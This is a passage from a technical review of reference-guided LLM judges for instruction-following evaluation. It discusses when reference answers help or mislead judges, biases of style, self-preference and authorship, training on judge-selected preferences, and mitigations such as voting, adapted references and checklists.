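On AlpacaEval, the weaker references greatly lowered the final score, but most of the drop occurred during imitation. Showing them to the judge still added 1.8 points, compared with 5.6 for DeepSeek-V3's references. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with more coding and maths, the weaker references added 16.6 points and DeepSeek-V3's added 4.9. The 16.6-point gain is so large partly because the reference-free judge added only one point to the imitation score. The experiment suggests that a judge can still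 benefit from weaker references, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How many references have to be good

Whether a set of references is worth using depends on how much the good ones help, how much the bad ones hurt, and how many of each there are. Suppose a good reference raises the judge's accuracy by *g* percentage points, a bad one lowers it by *l* points, and a share *q* of the references are good. The average change in accuracy is

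*qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*

This is positive when *q*(*g* + *l*) is greater than *l*, so the references pay when

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

For example, if a good reference raises accuracy by 10 points and a bad one lowers it by 30, more than 75% of the references must be good for accuracy to improve overall. These numbers are invented because no study has measured both effects for instruction adherence on the same pairs. With 80% good references, accuracy rises by 8 − 6 = 2 points. With 70%, it falls by 9 − 7 = 2 points. If a bad reference lowers accuracy by 10 points instead, more than half must be good.

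In the original MT-Bench set, 25 of the 40 references (62.5%) were sound. On the finance questions in *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o answered 68% correctly and the other five models between 35% and 52%. If wrong references did as much harm as in the example, a judge would do better with no reference than with answers from any of these models. But the real harm could be smaller, and most instructions are easier to follow than finance questions are to answer.

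The threshold also depends on the judge. In the extreme case where a judge always gives the right verdict with a good reference and the wrong verdict with a bad one, references help only if they are right more often than the judge is without them. If the judge's accuracy without a reference is 85%, a good reference adds 15 points and a bad one subtracts 85, so more than 85% of the references must be good. If its accuracy is 60%, the threshold is 60%. This is one reason why a weak judge may benefit from mediocre references that would not help a strong one.

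By the same formula, a gain close to zero might combine gains from good references with losses from bad ones. If 60% of Tulu-2-7B's references were good, for instance, Llama-3.1-70B's result would mean that each bad reference hurt about one and a half times as much as each good one helped.

References are often partly right, and the values of *g* and *l* depend on the prompt and the kind of task. A developer should therefore estimate the threshold separately for different kinds of instruction. References might help with arithmetic, where they are easy to check, but not with instructions that have many requirements.

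### Errors that the judge would make anyway

When a judge writes its own references, they tend to be wrong on the questions that are hard for it. Mistakes in another writer's references are more likely to be on questions the judge can answer, so it has a chance of detecting them.

In an invented example, a judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer in each of 1,000 cases. Without a reference, it chooses correctly in 90% of the 800 cases where it can answer the question itself and in 50% of the other 200. A good reference raises its accuracy to 95% on any question. A wrong reference lowers it to 25% on questions the judge can't answer itself, but only to 75% on those it can, because it sometimes detects the mistake.

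Both sets of references below are wrong on 20% of the 1,000 questions. The judge's own references are wrong on exactly the 200 questions it can't answer, while the other writer's mistakes are spread evenly over all 1,000.

| References | Right on the 800 it can answer | Right on the other 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 100 | 820 |
| The judge's own | 760 | 50 | 810 |
| Another writer's | 728 | 162 | 890 |

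The two sets contain the same number of errors, but the judge's own references slightly reduce accuracy, while the other writer's raise it by seven percentage points. The judge's own references raise accuracy by only 5 points when they are good (*g*), because the judge was already doing well on those questions, and lower it by 25 when they are wrong (*l*). By the break-even formula, more than 83% of them would have to be good for the set to raise accuracy. The other writer's references raise accuracy by 13 points when good and lower it by 17 when wrong, so their threshold is 57%.

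The advantage of the other writer depends on how well the judge resists wrong references. If accuracy fell to 25% with every wrong reference, even on questions the judge could answer, the total would be 810 for both sets. A judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 did would therefore gain little from having errors spread over different questions and would need more accurate references instead.

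The figures from *No Free Labels* suggest that a judge's own wrong references may do less harm than in this example. On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, their agreement with the analysts was about as low without a reference as with their own. Because agreement was already low, a wrong reference had less room to lower it further. But a developer still couldn't use such references to fix the judge's most difficult cases.

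Even if a different model writes the references, its errors may not be independent of the judge's, since the two models may share a misconception. A developer can check for this by having both models answer a sample of questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. If each is wrong on 20% of the questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. A much higher figure means that the second model adds less protection than a developer would expect from its accuracy.

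### References that misread the instruction

Instructions that resemble a more familiar request are especially easy to misread. For example, one LLMBar pair is about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", but the more common phrase is "bigger fish to fry". A model writing a reference might explain the common phrase by mistake. Its reference would then almost match the off-instruction output and would reinforce the error of a judge that had also overlooked the word "smaller".

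The same could happen with many of the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, since the off-instruction output in each pair answers a similar instruction. This probably isn't common with capable reference writers. Even the judges' own references usually improved accuracy on these two subsets, which suggests that models often read the instruction correctly when they see it without the competing outputs. But accuracy can improve on average even if the reference made the judge certain of the wrong answer on a few pairs.

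The experiments above don't measure this effect directly. Krumdick and colleagues included deliberately wrong and random references, but for questions about correctness. *Judging Against the Reference* swapped short factual answers. Shi and colleagues used the Adversarial pairs, but the references from their weaker writers were still attempts to follow the instruction, and they never deliberately supplied one that broke it. Correcting 23 of GPT-4o's references improved accuracy on those pairs, so some of the originals may have been harmful, but the experiment doesn't separate misreadings from other faults.

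LLMBar would be well suited to testing this directly. For each of the 226 Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, a capable model could answer both the original instruction and the similar one that produced the off-instruction output. The judge would then compare the same two outputs once with no reference, once with the answer to the original instruction, and once with the answer to the similar one. The prompt would have to stay the same apart from the reference and any mention of it.

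The difference between the first two conditions would estimate *g* for these pairs, and the difference between the first and third would estimate *l*. The estimate of *l* would probably be close to the worst case, because every wrong reference would answer the same task as the off-instruction output. A writer who misreads an instruction by accident may produce a reference that resembles neither output, which would probably do less damage.

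## How a reference's style and length affect the verdict

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when an instruction has many good answers. The reference shows only one of them, and the judge may penalise an output for taking a different approach. Consider another constructed example:

- **Instruction:** Write a birthday message for a colleague who is about to retire.
- **Output A:** Happy birthday! Only three more Mondays to go, and we're all jealous.
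- **Output B:** Happy birthday, and thank you for your patience and good advice over the years. We will miss you, and we hope retirement brings long mornings and plenty of time for the garden.
- **Reference:** Happy birthday! Enjoy the cake, because next year you'll have to buy your own.

Both outputs follow the instruction. But the reference is a short joke, like Output A, and under RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference, the judge would penalize Output B for its thanks. If the reference's writer had preferred a warm paragraph, Output A might have looked incomplete. In the bridge example, the reference's form helped because the instruction required a question. This instruction doesn't require a joke, so the judge has to work out which features of the reference the task requires and which are the writer's choice.

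Suppose that good answers to an instruction take one of four equally common approaches, and that the reference and two valid outputs each take one independently. Exactly one of the outputs will share the reference's approach in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of pairs. A judge that relies on resemblance will then prefer that output for a reason unrelated to the instruction.

This problem can't show up in LLMBar, because it excludes pairs in which both outputs follow the instruction equally well. But resemblance to the reference can also lead to a wrong verdict. If the instruction had asked for a word of thanks, Output B would comply and Output A wouldn't. The reference "Happy birthday, and thanks for never replying to all!" would also comply, but it would still be much closer to Output A in tone and length.

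### Changing the form but not the content

A direct test would use two versions of each reference with the same content, one short and one long, or one plain and one full of headings. The judge would compare the same outputs with each version. Some pairs would contain a short and a long output that follow the instruction equally well. If the short output won 60% of the time with the short reference and 45% with the long one, the reference's length would have changed the win rate by 15 percentage points. On pairs where one output is known to be better, the same test would show how much accuracy the judge loses.

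A search found no experiment that changes a reference's wording while keeping its content, although one may exist. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests a change in content instead. Its judges check the values that a model passes to software tools. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text alone. On two benchmarks, the four judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. A small edit to a reference can therefore change many verdicts, but the experiment didn't test edits to style.

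The effect of length is especially hard to isolate because a longer reference usually contains more information. The study that shortened references for TruthfulQA found no loss of accuracy, but the cuts removed content as well as words. Padding a reference adds words without adding information, but it makes the reference a worse example of a good answer.

Changing the writer changes a reference's content as well as its style. Shi and colleagues repeated their test of the eleven open judges with references from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. With every writer, RefEval and RefMatch were both more accurate on average than the prompts without a reference, so the benefit doesn't depend on GPT-4o's style. But the verdicts on individual pairs may still have changed with the writer, and a count of those pairs would be more informative here.

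The form of a text can affect how AI judges score it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had passages rewritten without changing their meaning, then had language models rate how relevant they were to a search query. The models tended to give short passages lower ratings. A short reference might offset this tendency by showing that a brief answer is enough, while a long one might reinforce it. The study didn't involve references, so it didn't test either effect.

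### When the reference and an output come from the same family

Suppose GPT-4o writes the reference, and the judge compares an output from another OpenAI model with one from a Llama model. The OpenAI output may be closer to the reference in phrasing, layout and length, so the judge could favor it even if both outputs follow the instruction equally well. This kind of resemblance may partly explain why HREF's similarity metrics worked better with GPT-4 Turbo's references than with human-written ones.

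If the judge belongs to the same family too, that style may be familiar to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Compared with human evaluators, the judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. A judge could therefore favour output from its own family even without a reference, and a reference in the same style might strengthen that preference. I found no direct test of this combination either.

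The Adversarial pairs in LLMBar offer some indirect evidence that judges don't choose an output mainly because it comes from the same model family as the reference. Many of the off-instruction outputs came from OpenAI models, while the competing outputs in the largest subset came from a small LLaMA model. A strong preference for the reference's family should have made the judges less accurate with GPT-4o's references, but their accuracy was about 7 points higher with RefEval than with Ref-Free. The OpenAI outputs were from older models, however, so their style may not have been very close to GPT-4o's.

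### Does a reference reduce self-preference?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. A reference could reduce self-preference by giving the judge an outside standard, but could also increase it, particularly if the judge wrote both the reference and one of the outputs.

In an early study, *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from each of three datasets, then mark all the answers, including their own, as true or false against a reference. Badshah and Sajjad saw no significant self-preference and credited the references for this. But they did not report the same judgments without references, so we can't tell whether there was any self-preference to remove. Many of the questions also had short factual answers, so style could matter little.

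In their figures for individual judges, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with human annotators less than Mistral 7B did when both judged Llama's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for Llama and 0.86 for Mistral, or roughly six disagreements in 100 compared with three. Kappa doesn't show whether Llama was too lenient or too strict, and a difference of three answers is too small to settle the matter.

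A much larger study, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), found that self-preference persists with references. The researchers had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with about ten human-written captions per picture as references and once without references. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared each model's score for its own captions with the scores the other models gave them, after adjusting for each judge's generosity and the spread of its scores. All 12 models favoured their own captions in both conditions. Some also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, preferred those from the LLaVA family.

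This study does not show by how many points a reference changes self-preference, because the method divides each difference by the spread of the judges' scores. If references made all the judges agree more closely, the bias could shrink in points while its standardised value stayed the same. The single-sentence captions are also a narrow test of style.

Scoring against written criteria doesn't remove self-preference either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On two of its benchmarks, one about health and one about coding, the bias grew with the length of the output, possibly because long outputs are harder to evaluate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the judged text is one influence on self-preference and can be changed to reduce it. Both studies examined the style or length of outputs rather than references,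 so their results can only suggest how a reference's style or length might affect the verdict.

### Telling the judge who wrote the reference

A prompt can also name the writer of a reference, as Zeng and colleagues' prompt does. If judges give more weight to some writers than to others, naming the writer could change how closely they follow the same reference.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels on the outputs themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers told the judge, for example, that a person had written the first story and a language model the second, and then reversed the labels. The table shows how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the label named first.

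| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or language model | +4 | +16 | +6 | +22 |
| Human or unknown | +7 | +14 | +3 | +6 |
| Language model or unknown | +4 | +4 | +5 | +5 |
| Expert or unknown | +18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With only 100 pairs per condition, the smaller shifts could be due to chance. The largest shifts between human and model labels were for stories, where quality is a matter of taste and a judge has less evidence to base a verdict on. None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. The paper ranks experts above other human writers but did not compare those two labels directly.

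A label may matter more when it supports a claim. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), judges could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. A false note about the result, attributed to a domain expert, still reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect was largest when the note was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length.

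A reference is a weaker hint than such a note because it doesn't specify which output should win. But in RefEval, the judge is told that the reference is effective and factually correct. If the judge were also told that an expert wrote it, the judge might favor outputs that match the expert's tone and format as well as the facts. Neither study labeled references by author, so this is a guess. A simple test would be to change the named author and keep the text the same.

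### Attaching a score to the reference

When a judge scores one output at a time, the prompt sometimes includes a score for the reference. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined how this affects five judges on two benchmarks with human scores from 1 to 5. Each benchmark already had a reference with a score of 5. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to match each score's description and checking that it did.

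References with scores from 1 to 4 moved the judges' scores closer to the reference's score. The effect was particularly strong for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. A judge that sees an average answer marked 3 should still give a better output a 4 or 5.

Reference answers that merited a score of 5 had less of this effect and gave the closest match with human scores. GPT-4o still changed its score for 45.5% of the outputs on one benchmark when it had such a reference, compared with 16.5% to 23.6% when the researchers only reordered the scoring criteria or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Many of those changes were probably corrections, since agreement with people improved.

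The experiment can't separate the effect of a reference's score from that of its text, because a reference with a score of 2 was also a worse answer. The source varied too, since the benchmarks supplied the top-scoring references and OpenAI models wrote the rest. Giving the same text different scores would isolate the effect of the score. The effect may be smaller in pairwise comparisons, where the judge doesn't give a score that could move towards the reference's.

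### Turning verdicts into training data

A judge's slight preference for the reference's style may hardly matter in an evaluation, but its effect can accumulate in training. Suppose a judge picks the output closer to the reference in style in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. This bias could easily go undetected in a test on 100 pairs. Over 60,000 training pairs, the preferred style would win about 33,000 times and lose about 27,000, and the model would learn from the difference.

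In the first stage of their training experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two models to imitate DeepSeek-V3's references for 60,000 instructions from the existing UltraFeedback collection. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with only basic instruction training. In the second stage, each model judged five of its own answers to each instruction, and the answers it rated best and worst became a training pair.

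The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*, the model minimises

−log σ(β[log(*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The formula doesn't include why an answer won, so winning by sounding like DeepSeek-V3 has the same effect as winning by following the instruction.

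Having the judge pick the best and worst of five answers may add to the problem. On an easy instruction, all five may comply, so the judge has to choose by length, tone or resemblance to the reference.

Shi and colleagues chose the winners with BERTScore and ArmoRM, as well as with ROUGE and judges with and without references. BERTScore uses vectors from a language model to compare words by meaning. ArmoRM is a model trained on preference data to score answers without references. All the methods in the lower part of the table started from the models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.

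| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| *Then preferences from* | | | | |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Ref-Free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| RefEval judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
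| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval did better than the reference-free judge in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. On Arena-Hard the margins of error overlap, and the 2.3-point gain for Qwen could well be chance. ArmoRM did about as well as RefEval in this stage without any references, so references aren't the only way to get a good training signal. Their advantage is that the developer doesn't need preference data to train a separate scoring model.

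On AlpacaEval, the two overlap measures added only 2.1 to 6.5 points to imitation, while RefEval added about 20. On Arena-Hard they added 8.0 to 10.9 points, roughly half of RefEval's gain or more, and for Llama, BERTScore was almost level with the reference-free judge. We would expect this pattern if overlap with a single reference is a poor guide on AlpacaEval's more open-ended instructions, which have many good answers, and a better one on Arena-Hard's coding and maths, where correct answers have more in common.

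References also helped RefEval most clearly on coding and maths. On creative tasks, the gain over the reference-free judge was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training before it can use a reference well on open-ended tasks.

### What the benchmark gains leave open

These scores don't show whether the trained models became better at following instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o does the same on Arena-Hard. Those judges may reward the same polish that misleads judges on LLMBar. The AlpacaEval scores correct for length, but not for tone or layout.

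DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. A model that becomes more like it will probably score higher, whether it has learned to meet requirements or just to write in a style that the judges score highly. The comparison between RefEval and Ref-Free doesn't separate these two explanations, because the references could improve the choice of winners in both ways.

The references also influence the reference-free judge. It had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3, so it may prefer answers in that style. The difference between the two judges therefore measures only the gain from showing the references again. A more direct test of adherence would be to give all the trained models instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required heading.

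Overlap can be a more useful reward than these results suggest. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, the word-sequence measure from machine translation, as the reward for training models that had not yet had the usual instruction training. Its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, has a model write several answers to an instruction and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. BERTScore and a combination of BLEU and ROUGE worked about as well as BLEU. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve general instruction following, so the training procedure alone does not explain the improvement.

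*BLEUBERI*'s results may differ from Shi and colleagues' partly because the models had different starting points. Shi and colleagues' models had already imitated the references before the overlap rewards were applied, so they may have had less left to learn from word overlap than the models in *BLEUBERI*. The training methods also differed, so the scores can't be compared directly.

*BLEUBERI* also checked whether training towards a single reference harms creative work. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 on creative tasks after training with BLEU, 67.2 with a reward model and 60.4 after imitation alone. The paper calls these results similar, although imitation was more than six points behind both. On this evidence, the BLEU reward did little or no damage to the average quality of creative answers, but an average score doesn't measure variety. A model could write a good birthday message every time but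 have learned to make every one a joke. Sampling 20 messages from it before and after training would show whether it had stopped writing warm ones.

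## Ways to keep the information and reduce the pull

If the only reference for a birthday message is a joke, a judge may treat joking as a requirement. A developer can try to keep what is useful in a reference, such as a fact or an example of the right kind of answer, and reduce the influence of its other features. They can use several references, adapt the reference to the outputs, turn it into a list of requirements, or check it before use.

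These methods require different amounts of computation, mainly because some of the extra text can be used for every comparison for an instruction, while some can be used for only one pair. The table is based on the size of Shi and colleagues' training set, which has 60,000 instructions with ten comparisons each, and counts one presentation order.

| Method | Texts to write | Verdicts | Error it mainly addresses |
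|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 60,000 references | 600,000 | The judge loses sight of the task |
| Vote over five references | 300,000 references | 3,000,000 | One writer's style, approach or isolated mistake |
| Reference adapted to each pair | 600,000 revisions | 600,000 | The reference resembles neither output |
| Checklist and reference | 60,000 of each | 600,000 | The judge rewards resemblance |
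| Check on each reference | 60,000 references, 60,000 checks | 600,000 | The reference breaks the instruction |
| Verdicts with and without the reference | 60,000 references | 1,200,000 | The reference spoils a correct verdict |

### Several references and a vote

Shi and colleagues pooled five references for each instruction, from GPT-4o and the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The judge compared the same two outputs once with each reference, and the output with more votes won. Each call contained only one reference, so an odd feature of one reference could affect only one vote.

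The eleven open judges averaged 81.4% accuracy with one reference, 82.2% when voting across three and 82.3% across five. The 81.4% is higher than the 79.1% for GPT-4o's references in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. But its results for four of the five datasets show a similar gain from voting, from 78.2% to 78.9%. Most of that gain came from the Natural pairs and InstruSum. Voting made almost no difference on the Adversarial pairs (74.9% with one reference, 74.8% with voting).

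These gains are much smaller than independent votes would give. If each verdict had an 81.4% chance of being right, regardless of the others, a majority of three would be right about 91% of the time and a majority of five about 95%. The votes must therefore have shared mistakes. One reason may be that the same judge casts all of them and can be misled by the same polished output whichever reference it sees. The references may also contain the same mistake.

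Suppose each of five writers misreads 20% of a set of tricky instructions, such as the one about "smaller fish to fry". If their mistakes are independent, three or more writers will misread only about 6% of the instructions, but if they all misread the same ones, the majority will still be wrong on 20%. The votes may even be unanimous, which a developer could take as a sign that the verdict is reliable. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their writers made the same mistake. Voting is more promising when the references differ on points the instruction leaves open, such as whether a birthday message is funny or warm.

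Putting all the references in one prompt takes less compute, because the judge makes only one comparison. Shi and colleagues tried this with three references, asking the judge either which output was more similar to the references overall or which best matched any one of them. Matching any one reference averaged 74.8% over the four datasets, compared with 76.2% for overall similarity and 77.0% for RefMatch with a single reference. It did worst even though it seems better suited to open-ended instructions, since a good output has to match only one approach.

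Both prompts scored at least six points below RefMatch on the Adversarial pairs, but overall similarity had the best result of any method on MT-Bench (78.1%). The prompts differ from RefMatch in wording as well as in the number of references, so the extra references may not have caused the lower Adversarial scores.

### A reference made from one of the outputs

Another approach is to write a reference that resembles the outputs, so that fewer of the differences between them and the reference are irrelevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REVISEVAL*, do this in three steps:

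1. They pick one of the two outputs at random.
2. A model revises that output to follow the instruction better. It also sees the other output, with a warning that this one is not necessarily better. If the chosen output is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
3. The judge receives the revised text as a "reliable" reference, compares both outputs with it, and picks the better one.

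In one of their examples, the instruction is to put the words "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. The first output is "Happy -> Emotions" and the second, which people preferred, is "Emotions". GPT-4 had called the words synonyms in its own answer, which resembled neither output, and with this answer as the reference it chose the first output. With the adapted reference, "Emotions", it chose the second. But this reference is identical to the second output, so the reviser had largely decided the verdict before the judging began.

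The next table shows the results when GPT-4 wrote the references and judged the outputs. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of verdicts that changed when the outputs swapped places.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%; 10.3% | 70.9%; 20.0% | 72.6%; 17.9% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5%; 6.5% | 67.7%; 22.2% | 79.9%; 11.2% |
| Adapted | 83.0%; 5.9% | 72.9%; 19.9% | 79.0%; 7.9% |

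On AlpacaFarm, an ordinary reference lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while an adapted one raised it by 2.0. One would expect this if the ordinary reference often took a different approach from both outputs. Similarly, when GPT-4 scored story endings, the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.33 without a reference, 0.25 with a human-written ending and 0.35 with an adapted one.

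On LLMBar, verdicts were no more accurate with the adapted references than with GPT-4's own answers, although swapping the order of the outputs changed fewer verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many LLMBar instructions have a single best answer, so there is less to gain from adapting the reference.

The adapted reference takes an extra call per pair, so the added computation might help by itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair three times without a reference and took a majority vote. The vote reached 74.9% on LLMBar, about four points below the adapted references.

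For a weaker judge, which model wrote the reference mattered more than whether it was a direct answer or a revision. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1% on LLMBar without a reference. With references from a Llama model, it scored 58.9% with direct answers and 57.8% with revisions. With references from GPT-4, it scored 63.0% with direct answers and 64.9% with revisions.

#### When the revised output misread the instruction

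Adapting an output that doesn't follow the instruction could carry its mistake into the reference. A reviser given Output B in the bridge example might tighten the prose and check the price without noticing that the text should be a question. The resulting reference would favour Output B even more than an independently written paragraph would. Choosing the output at random balances this bias over many pairs, but the judgment of any one pair can still be skewed.

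Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they revised each output separately. Each revision resembled its source much more than it resembled the other output, so using it as a reference biased the judgment towards the source. Their final method therefore gives the reviser both outputs, which may also help it detect when they answer different questions.

There is some evidence that the reviser corrects mistakes. For instance, it changed a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius from 77 to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. GPT-4o also rated the adapted LLMBar references at 4.75 out of 5 for correctness, compared with about 3.2 for the original outputs. But the original conversion was for the right task and only had the wrong number, which is easier to fix than an answer to the wrong task. A reference could also get a high correctness score by correctly answering a similar instruction instead of the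 one given.

A better test would split the LLMBar results by which output the reviser started from, since the published accuracy combines the two cases. If accuracy were much lower when the reviser started from the off-instruction output, the reference would probably still contain that output's misreading of the instruction. Anyone who recorded which output was randomly chosen could make this comparison without rerunning the judge.

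### Requirements instead of resemblance

With a checklist, the judge checks whether each output does what the instruction requires, rather than whether it looks like the reference. *CAMIEval* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with three general questions about whether an output is relevant, is factually correct and strictly follows the instruction. A model then rewrites these questions for each instruction.

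For the instruction "Suggest a snack that you can make in under 5 minutes", one of the rewritten questions is whether the output gives exactly one suggestion. This helps the judge choose an output that suggests a peanut butter and banana sandwich over one that lists five snacks. The reference, avocado toast, is also a single snack, but only the question makes it explicit that the number matters. The sandwich meets this requirement even though it has nothing else in common with the toast.

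Fan and colleagues tested the questions and the reference separately on LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, giving the four subsets equal weight.

| What the judge had | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought only | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| Chain-of-thought and a reference | 81.6% | 73.8% |
| Specific questions | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Specific questions and a reference | 86.7% | 79.6% |

The questions helped more than the reference, and each judge did best when it had both. With the reference and only the general questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.4% and Qwen2.5-72B's was 78.2%. Rewriting the questions for each instruction therefore added only about two points, so the general questions probably account for much of the benefit.

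Part of the advantage may also come from a weak baseline. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 85.4% on these pairs with Ref-Free alone. The two papers average the subsets differently, but a good set of general rules seems to achieve much of what the specific questions do. Judges of around 7 billion parameters gain most from a reference, but Fan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit judges of this size, which may not follow the longer prompt.

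#### Deriving the criteria from the reference

In the comparison above, the questions come from the instruction alone. When a judge scores one output at a time, Fan and colleagues also use the reference to find more criteria. They trained a small model with DPO to write weak answers, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. A judge compares one of these weak answers with the reference and turns each shortcoming it finds into a criterion.

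On InstruSum, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 with a reference alone, 0.54 when GPT-4o wrote the extra criteria without comparing a weak answer with the reference, and 0.57 with the full method. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlations were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.51 in the same order. The reference was therefore a useful source of criteria, at least for summaries with specific requirements.

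A simpler method is to split the reference into claims and check whether the output covers each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* compares this with giving the judge the whole reference and a short rubric. The judges decided whether the reference fully, partly or did not support an answer. The claim checklist was much more accurate on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations.

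| Judge | Whole reference | Claims from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 86.8% |

The checklist used 28% to 29% more tokens. The test also suited it, because half of the answers left out part of the reference's content and the labels counted any omission as a fault. The author also labelled 60 answers from three datasets by hand, and accepted nine of the ten incomplete ASQA answers among them as correct but not exhaustive. Against these labels, the checklist did slightly worse than the whole reference with all three judges. It was also very strict with new model-written answers, accepting only 16% to 38% of the full ones as complete, though some of those may have been incomplete, since nobody had checked them.

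These were factual questions, but the same strictness could harm judgments of instruction adherence. Splitting the bridge reference, "How much did the new bridge cost, and who paid for it?", into a checklist gives two items, the cost and who paid. Output B covers both, although it isn't a question, while Output A, the question about lorries, covers neither. The checklist would then make the reference's content a requirement and pull the judge towards Output B.

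One solution is to keep an item only if the instruction requires it. For the bridge, the judge would check whether the output is a single question about the new bridge that a journalist could ask. It would no longer check for the cost or the funding, and Output A would pass. For LLMBar's cube, the instruction requires the surface area, and the reference gives the value, 96. The reference then provides facts for checking the requirements but adds no new ones. Neither Fan and colleagues nor *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges* tested this filter. A test on LLMBar would compare the filtered list with the unfiltered one, using the same references and judge.

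### Checking the reference before use

The same list of requirements can help find a bad reference. A model first writes the list from the instruction alone, because a list written after seeing the reference might repeat its mistakes. A second model then checks the reference against each item. If the reference fails, the developer can correct it, get a new one from another writer, or judge that instruction without a reference.

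Another check is to give a model only the reference, have it predict the instruction, and have a second model compare the prediction with the real instruction. A paragraph praising the bridge would probably lead to a prediction like "Describe the new bridge", which would show that the writer answered the wrong task. This check would miss a broken word limit, because the reference doesn't show that there was one. Shi, Zhang, Fan and their colleagues did not test either check.

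How much a check helps depends on whether the checker notices the writer's mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 references are good. The checker wrongly rejects 10% of those, leaving 72. If it catches 70% of the 20 bad ones, 6 remain, and 92% of the references in use are good. If it catches only 20% of the bad ones because it tends to misread the same instructions as the writer, 16 remain, and the share is 82%, barely above the original 80%. A developer can estimate both rates by having a person label a few hundred references, including some for instructions that are easy to misread.

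### Counting corrected and spoiled verdicts

A reference can meet every requirement and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict. To detect this, a developer can run the judge with and without the reference on human-labeled pairs, then count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The next table shows two invented sets of references, tested with the same judge on the same 400 pairs.

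| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the reference | 320 | 320 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 24 | 64 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 8 | 48 |
| Right with the reference | 336 | 336 |
| Accuracy | 80% → 84% | 80% → 84% |

Both sets of references raise accuracy by four points, but the second turns six times as many correct verdicts into wrong ones. It may contain many bad references, or the prompt may make the judge follow them too closely. If the developer could fix the cause, the second set could raise accuracy much more than the first, because it corrects 64 verdicts.

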